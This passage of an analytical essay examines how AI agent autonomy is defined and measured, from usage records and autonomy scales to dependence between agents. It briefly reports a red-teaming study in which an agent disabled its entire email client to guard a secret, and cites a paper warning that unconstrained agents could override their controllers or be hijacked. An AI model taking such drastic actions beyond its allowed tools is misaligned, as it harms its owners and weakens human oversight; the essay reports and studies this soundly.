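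OpenAI cites this as evidence that agents "still require significant human steering", but the figure shows only that researchers intervened, not that the agents needed help. Some researchers will have rescued an agent that was hopelessly stuck, while others will have told an agent something it was about to find out, as Ana did, or changed their minds about what they wanted.

Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, completing 30 unaided and 40 with help, and failing the other 30. The number they could have completed by themselves ranges from 30, if all the help was essential, to 70, if none of it was. OpenAI could narrow this range by asking researchers not to intervene in a random sample of low-stakes tasks until the agent finished, then comparing the results with those for similar tasks where researchers could step in.

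In November, a second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that agents succeeded on their own more often in October than in March. Their success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. It also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the overall rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. If researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate more of it, the success rate rises even if the agents don't improve.

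Naam concludes from the unaided results that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. In the September data, OpenAI's agents succeeded without intervention on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and their 80% horizon was roughly 15 minutes. METR's figure for Mythos Preview is three hours, twelve times as long. With the later data, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools.

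Much of the gap may come from how the two sources time people's work. As Naam acknowledges, METR's times are those of generally skilled programmers, and a specialist in the relevant field might be up to ten times faster. At ten times faster, METR's three hours would become 18 minutes, close to OpenAI's figure. Naam also reports gaps of 33 and 41 times, but these compare workplace records with METR horizons that he estimated for newer models from their scores on a general index of AI capability.

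The workplace figures may also understate how often agents can succeed without help, since a task doesn't count as an unaided success if somebody intervened unnecessarily. Naam is still right that an OpenAI researcher deciding whether to leave an agent alone should rely on OpenAI's results rather than METR's, because OpenAI's come from the work she does, including its vague requests and broken tools.

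### Does only help during the task count?

If "no help at all" is taken literally, no existing agent is autonomous. People choose an agent's goals, produce the data and methods used to train it, build its tools and set up the computers it runs on. Even an AI that met the strict interpretation of AL5 and found its own research problems would depend on people for most of these things. Antsaklis compares "autonomous" with "optimal", which has meaning only when the goal and constraints are specified.

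The definition of human assistance leaves out work done before the task because only help during the task is meant to count. Similarly, nobody says that a surgeon had help with an operation because someone once taught her anatomy. This convention makes it possible for an agent to qualify as "fully autonomous."

However, people can often move help from during the task to before it. Suppose the reviewer in the software release writes her checks into a script that does the review automatically. If she finishes the script before the agents start, the human-free share of the release rises from 85% to 95%, even if writing it takes the same ten minutes as the review. If the script works only for this release, the agents have needed as much of her time as before. If the company uses it for the next 200 releases, it takes three seconds of her time per release, and it seems fair to treat the script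 as part of the agents' equipment.

This suggests counting the help people give for a particular task, whether before or during it, and leaving out what they prepare for tasks in general. Some cases will still be borderline, such as a script used for three releases, or a correction from last week that an agent saved in its memory. Anyone who claims that an agent worked without help should therefore say when the task began and what the agent had at that point.

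Benchmarks make the difficulty harder to notice because their designers give much of the help in advance. For a METR task, someone has already written instructions and a definite way to tell success from failure. A researcher may instead send an agent two lines and supply the missing details an hour later, and that second message counts as an intervention. Some of the gap between benchmarks and OpenAI's records may therefore reflect when people help rather than how much.

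### Full autonomy as freedom from constraints

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem because its definition does not depend on how much help an agent gets. It defines fully autonomous agents as systems that can write and execute their own code "beyond predefined constraints". A person may still give such an agent its goal. In the paper's example of the highest level of autonomy, a program receives a user's request, creates code to carry it out, and runs that code. At the level below, people decide which functions the system can use, and the system chooses among them.

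They argue that the risks to people increase as users give up more control. An agent free to run any code it writes could override the people meant to control it, and an attacker who hijacked it could do more damage. They therefore prefer semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control.

Their table of levels is looser than their definition, since it places any model that "creates & executes new code" at the top without mentioning constraints. If the coding agent in the software release runs its own code in a sealed test environment, it is fully autonomous according to the table but not according to the definition. Under the table, their argument applies to coding agents that many companies already use, while under the definition it applies only to agents that can act outside the limits people set. The definition fits their argument better, because the danger they describe comes from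 agents escaping human control.

Full autonomy in this sense is also separate from self-sufficiency. An agent could have a time horizon of 16 hours but do all its work inside a sealed environment, while another could be free to run any code but fail at nearly everything. Mitchell and colleagues would still worry about the second agent, because nothing limits what it does or the damage its mistakes could cause.

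## Levels and records of human involvement

A human-free share measured in minutes does not distinguish between kinds of human involvement. Five minutes spent approving a software release count the same as five minutes spent rewriting its code, although approving leaves far more decisions to the agent. Other scales rank agents by what the person does, such as giving orders, choosing between options, approving or watching.

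### Ten levels for a single decision

These scales go back to research on underwater robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people and computers could share control of undersea vehicles and distinguished ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person makes every decision. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, narrows them to a few, or suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. From level 7 up it acts without waiting for the person. At level 7 it always informs the person afterwards, at level 8 only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

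The approval in the software release is at level 5, because the new version can't go out until the person agrees. If the company instead gave her an hour to object before the release went out automatically, the decision would be at level 6. On a normal day she might do the same work under both rules. But if she were ill, the release would wait for her at level 5 and go ahead at level 6.

Other steps in the same release are at different levels. The coordinating agent plans without asking anybody, so planning is at level 7 or higher, depending on whom it informs. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) points out that the original table's title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", and that later researchers stretched it to cover whole teams of people and machines. Sheridan himself remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

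Johnson and his co-authors also doubt that the levels form a ranking. A computer that only narrows down the options may already have made most of the decision if the person has no other way of learning what the options are. Yet it seems to have less autonomy than a computer that picks the final option. For example, if a travel agent offers a customer three flights, all with the same airline, the agent has already chosen the airline.

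They also describe a machine in the middle of the scale that finds the options, selects one, carries it out and reports back, but does each of these only when a person asks. The scale rates it as semi-autonomous. That single rating doesn't show that the machine is fully self-sufficient, since it can do all the work, but has no self-directedness, since it does nothing on its own initiative.

### Five roles for the user

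Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, built a scale for agents that run on language models. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and name each level after the user's role. To illustrate the levels, they imagine a user who asks an agent to help her understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The agent can browse the web, run code and write documents. The request, model and tools stay the same at every level.

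| Level | User's role | What the agent does in the example | How the user controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code while the user does the research | Makes the plan and invokes the agent when she wants it |
| L2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads and summarises reports while the user analyses data | Edits the agent's work or takes it over at any time |
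| L3 | Consultant | Does the research, asking which literature to explore further and whether its references are reliable | Gives feedback, pauses the agent and requests changes |
| L4 | Approver | Works alone until it needs a password or consent to a consequential action | Removes the obstacle, or approves or rejects what the agent proposes |
| L5 | Observer | Produces the whole report, working around any obstacles | Reads the activity log and can shut the agent off |

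The roles distinguish kinds of help that a simple count would treat as the same. An L3 agent might ask the user what she wants from the report. An L4 agent picks a format, such as a casual document in bullet points, and asks her to confirm it. Each agent asks one question, which the user may need ten seconds to answer, but she shapes the report when she answers the L3 agent and can only accept or refuse the L4 agent's proposal.

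The user of an L5 agent still has oversight, since she can see what it does and switch it off, but she cannot redirect it. This is a weaker notion of full autonomy than the one Mitchell and colleagues warn about, in which the agent can act beyond the constraints people set.

The person in the software release is mainly an approver, which puts the agents as a group at L4. If she sends the code back after review and explains how the login page should work, she acts as a consultant for that part of the job, and the level drops to L3. A level therefore describes a typical way of working together, and a single job can move between levels.

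Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be an AI. They define the user as whoever makes the initial request for an agent's services, so when a coordinating agent gives work to a coding agent, the coordinating agent is the user. If the two revise the plan together and exchange drafts, the coding agent is at L2 with respect to its user, even though the person sees only the finished program and approves it. Most definitions of autonomy would ignore that exchange because no human took part. Feng and colleagues expect such levels to matter when developers combine agents. In a system of only L1 agents, every agent would wait for another to give it work, while a system of L5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit it.

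### Autonomy apart from agency and capability

The example shows that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from what the agent can do, since the model and tools stay fixed. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from capability, which is how well an agent performs, and from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, much as the Mars rovers did under NASA's engineers.

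An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it may have a great deal of autonomy if it runs in the background all day and processes thousands of sums without supervision. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

On this definition, an agent's level of autonomy does not by itself show how dangerous it is. The calculator agent has a high level but could hardly hurt anyone, and an agent with a low level can still be dangerous. Feng and colleagues consider tests of whether an agent can earn money by itself, which some AI companies use as a warning sign. An L5 agent that passes such a test looks riskier than an L4 agent that fails, but the two pose similar risks in practice if the L4 agent failed only because nobody was there to click "approve".

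"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing any of these. To find an agent's level, an evaluator would run it on a set of tasks with a user available to help. In the first round the user gives no help. If the agent falls short of the pass mark, the user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent passes. The agent's level is determined by the least user involvement it needs to pass.

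This test partly undoes the separation between autonomy and capability, because weaker agents need more help to pass. An agent with no means of consulting anyone is at L5 by design, but if it fails most of its tasks, it can't pass the first round, and the standby user has no way to help it in later rounds. A capable agent that keeps asking for advice but carries on if nobody replies could pass the first round and earn an L5 rating, even though its users would spend much of their time answering questions. Feng and colleagues also have the standby user log each request for involvement, and these logs fit their definition better than the pass mark does.

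### When asking for help shows more autonomy

On the scales described so far, more human involvement means less autonomy. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) adapts the levels that engineers use for self-driving vehicles, and at one point on its scale, more human involvement can go with more autonomy.

An L0 factory arm repeats its fixed motions even when the part it should pick up is missing. An L1 grammar checker suggests corrections for a writer to accept or reject. An L2 robot vacuum cleans a room by itself but needs a person to deal with new obstacles. An L3 surgical robot stitches a wound by itself and calls a surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. An L4 warehouse robot runs continuously inside a fenced site, where supervisors can override it. An L5 farming system plans the planting, irrigation and harvest, and revises its long-term strategy, without human oversight.

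The vacuum and the surgical robot both need people sometimes, but the surgical robot reaches L3 because it decides for itself when to hand over control. Suppose two such robots each close 100 wounds, and five of each robot's wounds start to bleed. The first robot calls the surgeon all five times. The second fails to detect the bleeding and keeps stitching. The second robot scores 100% on the share of operations completed without human help and the first scores 95%, even though the first has the ability that Mirsky's higher level requires. Counting only successful operations would lower the second robot's score for its five failures, but it would not raise the first robot's score for recognising when it needed help.

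More requests for help don't always indicate more autonomy. A robot that called the surgeon before every stitch would show no better judgement than one that never called. Good judgement means calling at the right moments, and counting the calls can't tell us whether the robot does that.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that often asked for instructions but still failed to ask when they should have. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to trick and break agents that had email accounts, chat, file storage and the power to run commands. The agents defaulted to asking for detailed instructions, even when their owners had told them to act autonomously. But one agent, which had no tool for deleting emails, disabled its whole email client to protect a secret and did not properly check that the secret was gone. Shapira and her co-authors, who include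 Mirsky, place the agents at L2 because the agents could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when to defer to their owners.

Shapira and colleagues interpret L3 more strictly than Mirsky's original description, requiring an agent to monitor its own limits and hand over control when appropriate. Mirsky requires that the agent have the autonomy to decide when to transfer control. An agent that is free to make this decision but makes it badly would therefore meet Mirsky's requirement but not theirs. Mirsky's wording is closer to self-directedness and theirs to competence, so the old ambiguity between the two recurs within L3.

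Mirsky also wants some agents to overrule the people they work with, as a guide dog does when its handler tells it to cross and a car is coming. The handler is closely involved, since he has just given the command, but the dog determines what happens. Even a precise measure of the handler's involvement would not show that.

### Scoring an agent's code without running it

If developers choose how much an agent involves its user, the software should reflect that choice. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) look for evidence of it in the orchestration code, which connects a language model to its tools, other agents and the user. Inspecting this code is cheaper than testing a running agent and avoids the risk that the agent will cause harm during the test.

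They score five attributes. Actions and environment determine the agent's possible impact, while the other three concern people's oversight of it.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools for specific actions | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | A container that protects the host computer | Access to the internet and the host computer |
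| Orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed order | Flexible interaction with a set limit | No limit on interaction |
| Human in the loop | Agents always consult the user | Agents consult the user about when to stop | Agents never consult the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Cihon and colleagues demonstrated the method on AutoGen, an open-source framework for building systems of agents. Developers using AutoGen set when an agent seeks human input ("always", "terminate" or "never"), and other settings limit how many rounds the agents may interact. A rater can often score an attribute by searching for the relevant setting.

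Three researchers scored ten applications and then agreed on final scores. Eight applications could run arbitrary code, and seven got the highest score for environment. Seven never consulted the user after starting, and three placed no limit on how long their agents could interact. All ten kept at least a log. In the results table, five are scored as having more user-friendly displays, which count as lower autonomy, but according to the paper's text, none received that score.

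The researchers measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 if they agree perfectly. It was 0.64 overall, which the paper calls substantial. Agreement was similar for orchestration (0.67), human in the loop (0.65) and environment (0.60), but lower for observability (0.47). It was lowest, at 0.30, for the actions an agent can take, which are central to assessing its potential impact. Developers can also add their own tools or bring in a second framework, so the standard setting may not show everything an agent can do.

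Including impact also changes what the scale measures. If a developer gives the coding agent in the release permission to run any code, its score for actions rises, even though the person still reviews and approves as before. By Feng and colleagues' definitions, the agent would have more agency but the same autonomy. The two approaches are compatible as long as the five attributes are kept separate, as they are in the AutoGen results, rather than added into a total with no clear meaning.

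Code shows when an agent has to ask for human input, but not much about what happens when it does. Someone inspecting the release code could see that the new version needs approval, but not whether the reviewer spends ten minutes on it or ten seconds. Even an AutoGen agent set to "always" may carry on after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply. Cihon and colleagues wonder how to compare an agent that needs approval after trying several search tools with one that needs it after every mouse click. They acknowledge that inspection misses behaviour that emerges only in use, such as how an agent adjusts to its user or what it does when an outside service fails. Feng and colleagues similarly object that code doesn't capture how user and agent interact.

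Systems with several agents cause another difficulty. One agent may talk to the user while directing many subagents that never do, so the human in the loop sees very little of what the system does. In two of the ten applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, one subagent consults a person and the others do not, according to the paper's text. The scoring rules put such a mixture in the middle category, but the results place Dream Team in the highest and GraphRAG in the lowest. A system's score evidently depends on which of its agents a rater looks at.

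A more robust finding is that most developers kept AutoGen's default settings for human oversight. The people who set a popular framework's defaults therefore decide, in practice, how much human oversight many agents get. Exceptions included Composio, which consistently overrode the default and ran code outside the protective container.

### What usage records show

Records of agents at work can fill in some of what code leaves out. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) drew on millions of interactions from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from its public API, through which customers build their own agents on Claude. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. The API covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic could not reliably link their requests into sessions, so it analysed individual tool calls, each a single use of a tool. Claude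 did most of the classifying, and for privacy reasons Anthropic's staff could not read the underlying data.

One measure was how long Claude Code works in a single turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Anthropic was more interested in the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds. This length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat. Anthropic suggests that the decline came partly from a doubling of the user base and people returning from the holidays to more narrowly defined projects.

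Anthropic infers that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It argues that if better models alone had made turns longer, turn length would have jumped with each new release, but it rose smoothly. This is some evidence for the inference, though users may take weeks to adopt a new model and longer to trust it with harder work, which would also smooth out the jumps.

The company supports the same inference by comparing its longest turns, at about 42 minutes, with METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. It adds that the two figures are not directly comparable, since METR's is in human working time. This caveat greatly weakens the argument, because an agent that worked seven times as fast as a person would do five hours' worth of human work in about 43 minutes, roughly the length of the longest turns.

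Like other measures based on clock time, turn length makes faster agents look less autonomous. Anthropic offers a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that produces output 2.5 times as fast. At that speed, a 45-minute turn spent entirely on producing output would take 18 minutes, though the user had given Claude the same freedom. Turns also get shorter when subagents work in parallel. Conversely, a turn can become very long because the agent hangs. About 17% of the interruptions that Anthropic sampled happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Turn length includes such periods, unlike Olsen and Goodrich's neglect time.

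The records of Anthropic's own staff are more informative because they cover both human interventions and task success. From August to December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. One would not expect success to rise if users had merely stopped paying attention. However, the two figures may cover different work, since the success rate applies only to the hardest tasks and the report gives interventions as an average per session. Claude also judged how hard the tasks were and whether they had succeeded.

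### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

By default, Claude Code asks users to approve each action, but they can let it approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did it in more than 40%. Claude gets more autonomous as its users gain experience, if autonomy is judged by approvals alone.

More experienced users approved actions less often but interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. "Human involvement" covers both, but approving an action unchanged is assistance without intervention, while stopping Claude to redirect it is an intervention.

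Counting all human actions can rank agents' autonomy differently from counting only interruptions. As an extreme example, suppose a newcomer and a veteran developer each run 100 turns with ten agent actions per turn, about the average in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a follow-up study from June. The newcomer approves all 1,000 actions and interrupts five turns, while the veteran approves none and interrupts nine. The newcomer has acted 1,005 times and the veteran nine times, so the veteran's agent is far more autonomous by a count of assistance, even though the veteran has changed its course almost twice as often.

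Experienced users may well be the better overseers, because a user who interrupts an agent has usually noticed something, while one who has to approve a thousand actions can easily stop reading them. Anthropic concludes that experienced users haven't necessarily given up oversight, and that oversight depends on being in a position to intervene. A definition that equates less human assistance with less human control would misdescribe these users.

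It is less certain how many of them were watching. Experienced users didn't interrupt in about 91% of their turns, and the records don't show whether they were watching and satisfied or were away. The interruption rate is also measured per turn, not per minute. If newcomers' turns lasted one minute and experienced users' turns lasted two, rates of 5% and 9% would amount to 5 and 4.5 interruptions per 100 minutes of work, so experienced users would interrupt slightly less often. Their turns are plausibly longer, since experts' prompts in the June study set off about 12 actions and novices' prompts about five, although "expert" there refers to a person's grasp of the task rather than the number of sessions.

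The rate may also be higher because experienced users take on harder tasks, as Anthropic points out, or because people who stay for 750 sessions worked differently from the start. Not every interruption corrects a mistake, either. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), but in 7% of cases they had received enough help to continue alone.

On the public API, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some human involvement, compared with 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that the gap arises because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement but sometimes reported involvement where there was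 none, so Anthropic treats both percentages as upper limits. If Claude made this mistake more often with one kind of task, the true gap could be larger or smaller than 20 points. Anthropic also can't see whether customers have someone check the agent's work later, so the figures could underestimate total human involvement.

Claude initiates some of the human involvement itself. In Claude Code, it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of the stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 12% it asked for credentials or access. Anthropic describes this as Claude limiting its own autonomy, but concedes in a footnote that stopping to ask is also a form of agency. Well-chosen stops would count in Claude's favour on Mirsky's scale, but the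 records don't establish that these were well chosen, and Anthropic warns that some of the questions may have been unnecessary.

Anthropic concludes that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells agents and benefits if they need less attention, but the evidence on experienced users fits its view. That evidence comes overwhelmingly from software, where people can test and compare an agent's output before releasing it. A doctor who waits to intervene until something looks wrong may be too late, and checking an agent's medical advice can take as much expertise as giving it.

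### Autonomy as a property of a deployment

The same version of Claude can need a person's approval for every action in one session and for none in the next. Anthropic therefore holds that autonomy belongs to a deployment rather than a model, and that it results from the model's behaviour, the user's oversight and the product's design. Feng and colleagues define autonomy by how much human involvement an agent's design requires, which gives developers the main role. The usage records suggest that developers set the limits, and that users and the agent determine how much people take part within them. A certificate could cap an agent's autonomy level, but it could not guarantee that users read the actions they approve.

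On this view, a claim about a model's autonomy is indefinite unless it specifies who uses the model, in what product and under what rules. If the company in the release example installs a better model but keeps the same approval rule, the reviewer's formal role doesn't change. If the reviewer starts approving every release unread, human involvement falls even though the model and the code are the same.

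A deployment that needs nobody's attention may still be very simple. Anthropic had Claude rate the autonomy of nearly a million API tool calls from 1 to 10, where low scores meant following explicit instructions and high scores meant operating independently. Automatically sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6, trading cryptocurrency for profit 7.7, and routine checks on whether a computer system was working 8.0. A reminder service can run for months without help while making hardly any decisions. Anthropic uses the ratings only to compare actions, but even this comparison seems to reflect the absence of people more than any ability to respond to circumstances.

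The June study came closer to measuring who decides. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, a classifier listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. A user can set a project's whole direction in one sentence, which adds almost nothing to a count of approvals, interruptions or minutes.

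These records all come from a single provider and compare Claude with the people who use it. When Claude divides a job among subagents, they may correct one another many times before the user gets a response. In the February figures, these exchanges all count as part of one uninterrupted turn.

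## Agents that depend on other agents

Anyone who defines autonomy by how much help an agent gets has to decide whether corrections from other agents count as help, and both answers have consequences that are hard to accept. Suppose the company in the release example replaces its human reviewer with an agent that runs the same checks and has the same power to send the code back or refuse the release. People now contribute nothing during the job, so the human-free share of the work rises from 85% to 100%. But the coordinating agent still has to wait for a reviewer and still can't release a version that the reviewer rejects.

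### A dilemma about whose help counts

The difficulty takes the form of a dilemma:

1. According to help-based definitions, an agent is autonomous to the degree that it works without help.
2. Either only help from people counts, or help from other agents counts too.
3. If only help from people counts, an agent can become fully autonomous with no change in what it can do or in what others can stop it from doing.
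4. If help from other agents counts too, an agent that directs many others is less autonomous than one that does the same job alone.
5. An acceptable account of autonomy has neither of these consequences.

It follows that help-based definitions don't give an acceptable account of autonomy.

Counting only human assistance misses an agent's dependence on other agents. Suppose a reviewing agent replaces the person who reviewed a coordinating agent's releases. If the person refused one release in twenty and the reviewing agent refuses one in four, the coordinating agent is refused five times as often as before, but the human-free share is 100%.

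Counting all help has the opposite effect. The coordinating agent does 10 minutes' worth of planning and others do the remaining 90, so it scores 10%. An agent that planned, coded and tested alone would score 85% with the same reviewer. The coordinating agent's score also falls as it directs more work. If a 10-minute plan set twenty subagents to work on a job worth 1,000 minutes, the planner would score 1%. The coding agent scores far higher than the agent directing it. Its whole task is to write the code, and it does all 50 minutes of that work, so it scores 100%, or 83% if the plan it received counts as help.

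Once the reviewer is replaced, no person can stop a bad release. This is an important loss of human control over the company's agents, but the relation between the coordinating agent and its reviewer stays the same.

Another plausible view is that a subagent's work isn't help, because the coordinating agent ordered it. On that view, the score depends on who is in charge as well as on who does the work, but the definition refers only to help.

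10% is a fair measure of the coordinating agent's self-sufficiency at making software, since it can't write code and does only that much of the job. But the figure badly understates the agent's self-directedness, because the agent makes the plan that the coding and testing agents follow. The dilemma is therefore most serious for anyone who wants a single figure to cover both.

### Where the agent ends

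The 10% applies only if we count the coordinating agent separately from its subagents. The company's customers might see them all as one agent. In *A Taxonomy of Autonomy in Multiagent Organisation*, Schillo and Fischer (2004) describe systems in which what looks like a single agent consists of many. They call such a unit a holon, a word Arthur Koestler coined for a whole that is also part of a larger whole. A holon has a head, which consists of the members that deal with outsiders and coordinate the work, and a body, which consists of the rest.

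If the coordinating agent is the head of a holon whose body is the coding and testing agents, the holon does 85 of the 100 minutes of work and scores 85% even when all help counts. If the holon also includes the reviewing agent, it scores 100%. The head alone scores 10%. How the work is divided among agents may also be an arbitrary engineering choice. A developer could have one copy of a language model plan, code and test in one long session, or run three copies with separate instructions. Both might produce the same program, but the agent that made the plan would score 85% in the first case and 10% in the second.

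It seems natural to draw the boundary around agents that have committed themselves to a common job. Commitments also hold Schillo and Fischer's holons together, but an agent can belong to several holons at once, as long as its commitments don't conflict. With this boundary, a testing agent that serves two product teams would be part of both teams' release agents, so its work would never count as help to either.

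How autonomous an agent is also depends on how its task is defined. Johnson and colleagues discuss the driverless cars in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a contest run by a US defence research agency. The cars were meant to be fully autonomous on a given course, but might be far from autonomous at going to a shop for groceries. Some could follow a road but not cope with traffic. One might call these semi-autonomous, but they would be fully autonomous if the task were to follow an empty road. Virtually any machine is fully autonomous at a small enough task. Someone who wants a high score can therefore either enlarge the agent to include its helpers or shrink the task until the agent needs no help.

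### Tools and services

The testing agent runs test programs on machines that the company rents. If the work of those programs counts as help, the testing agent does very little of the testing itself. If it doesn't count, developers can easily raise an agent's score by presenting the agents that help it as tools.

For example, the coordinating agent might call a function named "run tests" and get back a list of failures. A fixed script, a language model or a team of people at a testing firm could produce that list. The request and the kind of list returned are the same in each case, but the script would count as a tool, the language model as another agent, and the team as human assistance.

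Feng and colleagues count an agent's tools towards its agency, not its autonomy. This works well for a calculator but less well for the testing function, because someone still has to decide whether a tool or an agent is behind it.

A more useful test may be whether another party can withdraw or change something while the agent needs it. The coding agent can keep using a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a computer) installed on its own machine, even if the compiler's maker goes out of business. But the owner of an online testing service can switch it off at any time. By this test, the compiler is part of the agent's equipment, while the testing service makes the agent dependent on the service's owner. Some cases are still borderline, since the company could also take away the machine that holds the compiler.

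### Instructions that pass through other agents

Suppose a person tells the coordinating agent to leave the payment page alone, and the coordinating agent passes this on to the coding agent. The coding agent is following a human instruction, though no person has contacted it. If only direct contact counts as human assistance, a company can have all its subagents classed as unassisted by putting one agent between them and its staff. If every instruction that originated with a person counts, no subagent in the release is unassisted, because the whole job began with a person's request.

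It is also unclear how many times to count an instruction. Suppose a person spends five minutes correcting the coordinating agent, which relays the correction to ten coding agents, each with 45 minutes' worth of work to do. If each coding agent is rated separately, it has had five minutes of human help and scores 45/50, or 90%. As a group, the ten have done 450 minutes' worth of work with the same five minutes of help, and score 450/455, or about 99%. Averaging the individual scores would count those five minutes ten times.

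Instructions can also change as agents pass them on. A person might complain that the login page is slow, and the coordinating agent might then tell the coding agent to keep users' details in memory for an hour. The person wanted a faster page, but the coordinating agent chose a method that affects security. Separating the two contributions would require working out which parts of the instruction would have been different if the person had said something else.

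Schillo and Fischer call an agent representationally dependent if it relies on another to represent it to outsiders. If the coding agent can reach people only through the coordinating agent, it is dependent in this way and may be unable to find out whether "slow" meant two seconds or twenty, or whether the person would accept the security risk.

### Autonomy from whom, and for what

These problems are easier to handle if autonomy isn't a quantity an agent has by itself. The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi has defended this view since the 1990s. In *Dependence Relations among Autonomous Agents* (1992), Castelfranchi, Miceli and Cesta took a first step towards a computational theory of dependence. They argued that one agent's dependence on another predicts that the first will want to influence the second, and that the second will have power to influence the first.

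Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, then claimed that autonomy is a relational concept. He separated autonomy from the environment, which an agent lacks if outside stimuli simply trigger its behaviour, from autonomy from other agents. He also distinguished executive from motivational autonomy, roughly the freedom to choose how to pursue a goal and the freedom to choose the goal. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, add that autonomy is "situated", and tie it to a particular goal and a resource that the goal requires. A claim about autonomy therefore has several blanks to fill in:

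X is autonomous from Y, for goal G, with respect to M

Here M is an ability, resource or permission that X needs for the goal. A freelance translator whose goal is to translate a contract for a client may be autonomous from the client with respect to vocabulary, but not with respect to the contract itself if only he can send it to her.

*Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022) applies the same idea to both people and machines. X objectively depends on Y for a task if, in a given context and at a given time, X lacks the power to do it and Y has that power. An agent has the power if its probability of success is above a high threshold, and lacks it if that probability is below a lower one. If the thresholds were 90% and 50%, an agent that repairs a fault 30% of the time would depend on one that repairs it 95% of the time. It would be uncertain whether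 an agent that repairs it 70% of the time had the power.

The paper also gives a looser version in words, which includes cases where X has what it needs but finds it less convenient to use. Under that version, a man who takes a taxi depends on the driver even if his own car is in the garage. The stricter version is better here, because under the looser one almost any division of labour would count as dependence.

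Sichman (1998) turned the theory into a procedure in *DEPINT*, a program that simulates how agents form coalitions. An agent is autonomous for a goal if it has at least one plan in which it can perform every action itself. It is dependent if it has plans but can't carry out any of them alone. In his example of a research laboratory, a telecommunications expert can write a paper in that field without help, but depends on a colleague to review one on signal processing. The colleague depends on the telecommunications expert for a different review, so they have reason to trade. Both also want to review a paper on software engineering, but nobody in the laboratory can analyse it.

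### Dependence in the software release

To apply this to the release, assume that the coordinating agent can't write good enough code and that only the testing agent has access to the test machines.

| Who | Goal | Depends on | For |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating agent | Make the plan | Nobody | Nothing |
| Coordinating agent | Get the code written | Coding agent | An ability: programming |
| Coordinating agent | Get the code tested | Testing agent | A resource: the test machines |
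| Coordinating agent | Release the new version | Reviewer | Permission |
| Coding agent | Write the code the plan requires | Coordinating agent | A resource: the plan |
| Testing agent | Test the code | Coding agent | A resource: the code |
| Reviewer | Judge the test results | Testing agent | A resource: the results |

When the company replaces the person with the reviewing agent, the only change to the table is that "reviewer" now refers to an agent. Before the change, the coordinating agent wasn't autonomous from people for the goal of releasing the program. Now it is, unless a person can overrule the reviewing agent. It still isn't autonomous from its reviewer, but it can depend on another agent and be autonomous from people, so the case is no longer puzzling. The table also resolves the opposite difficulty, because the coordinating agent can depend on others for code and tests without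 being any less autonomous in planning.

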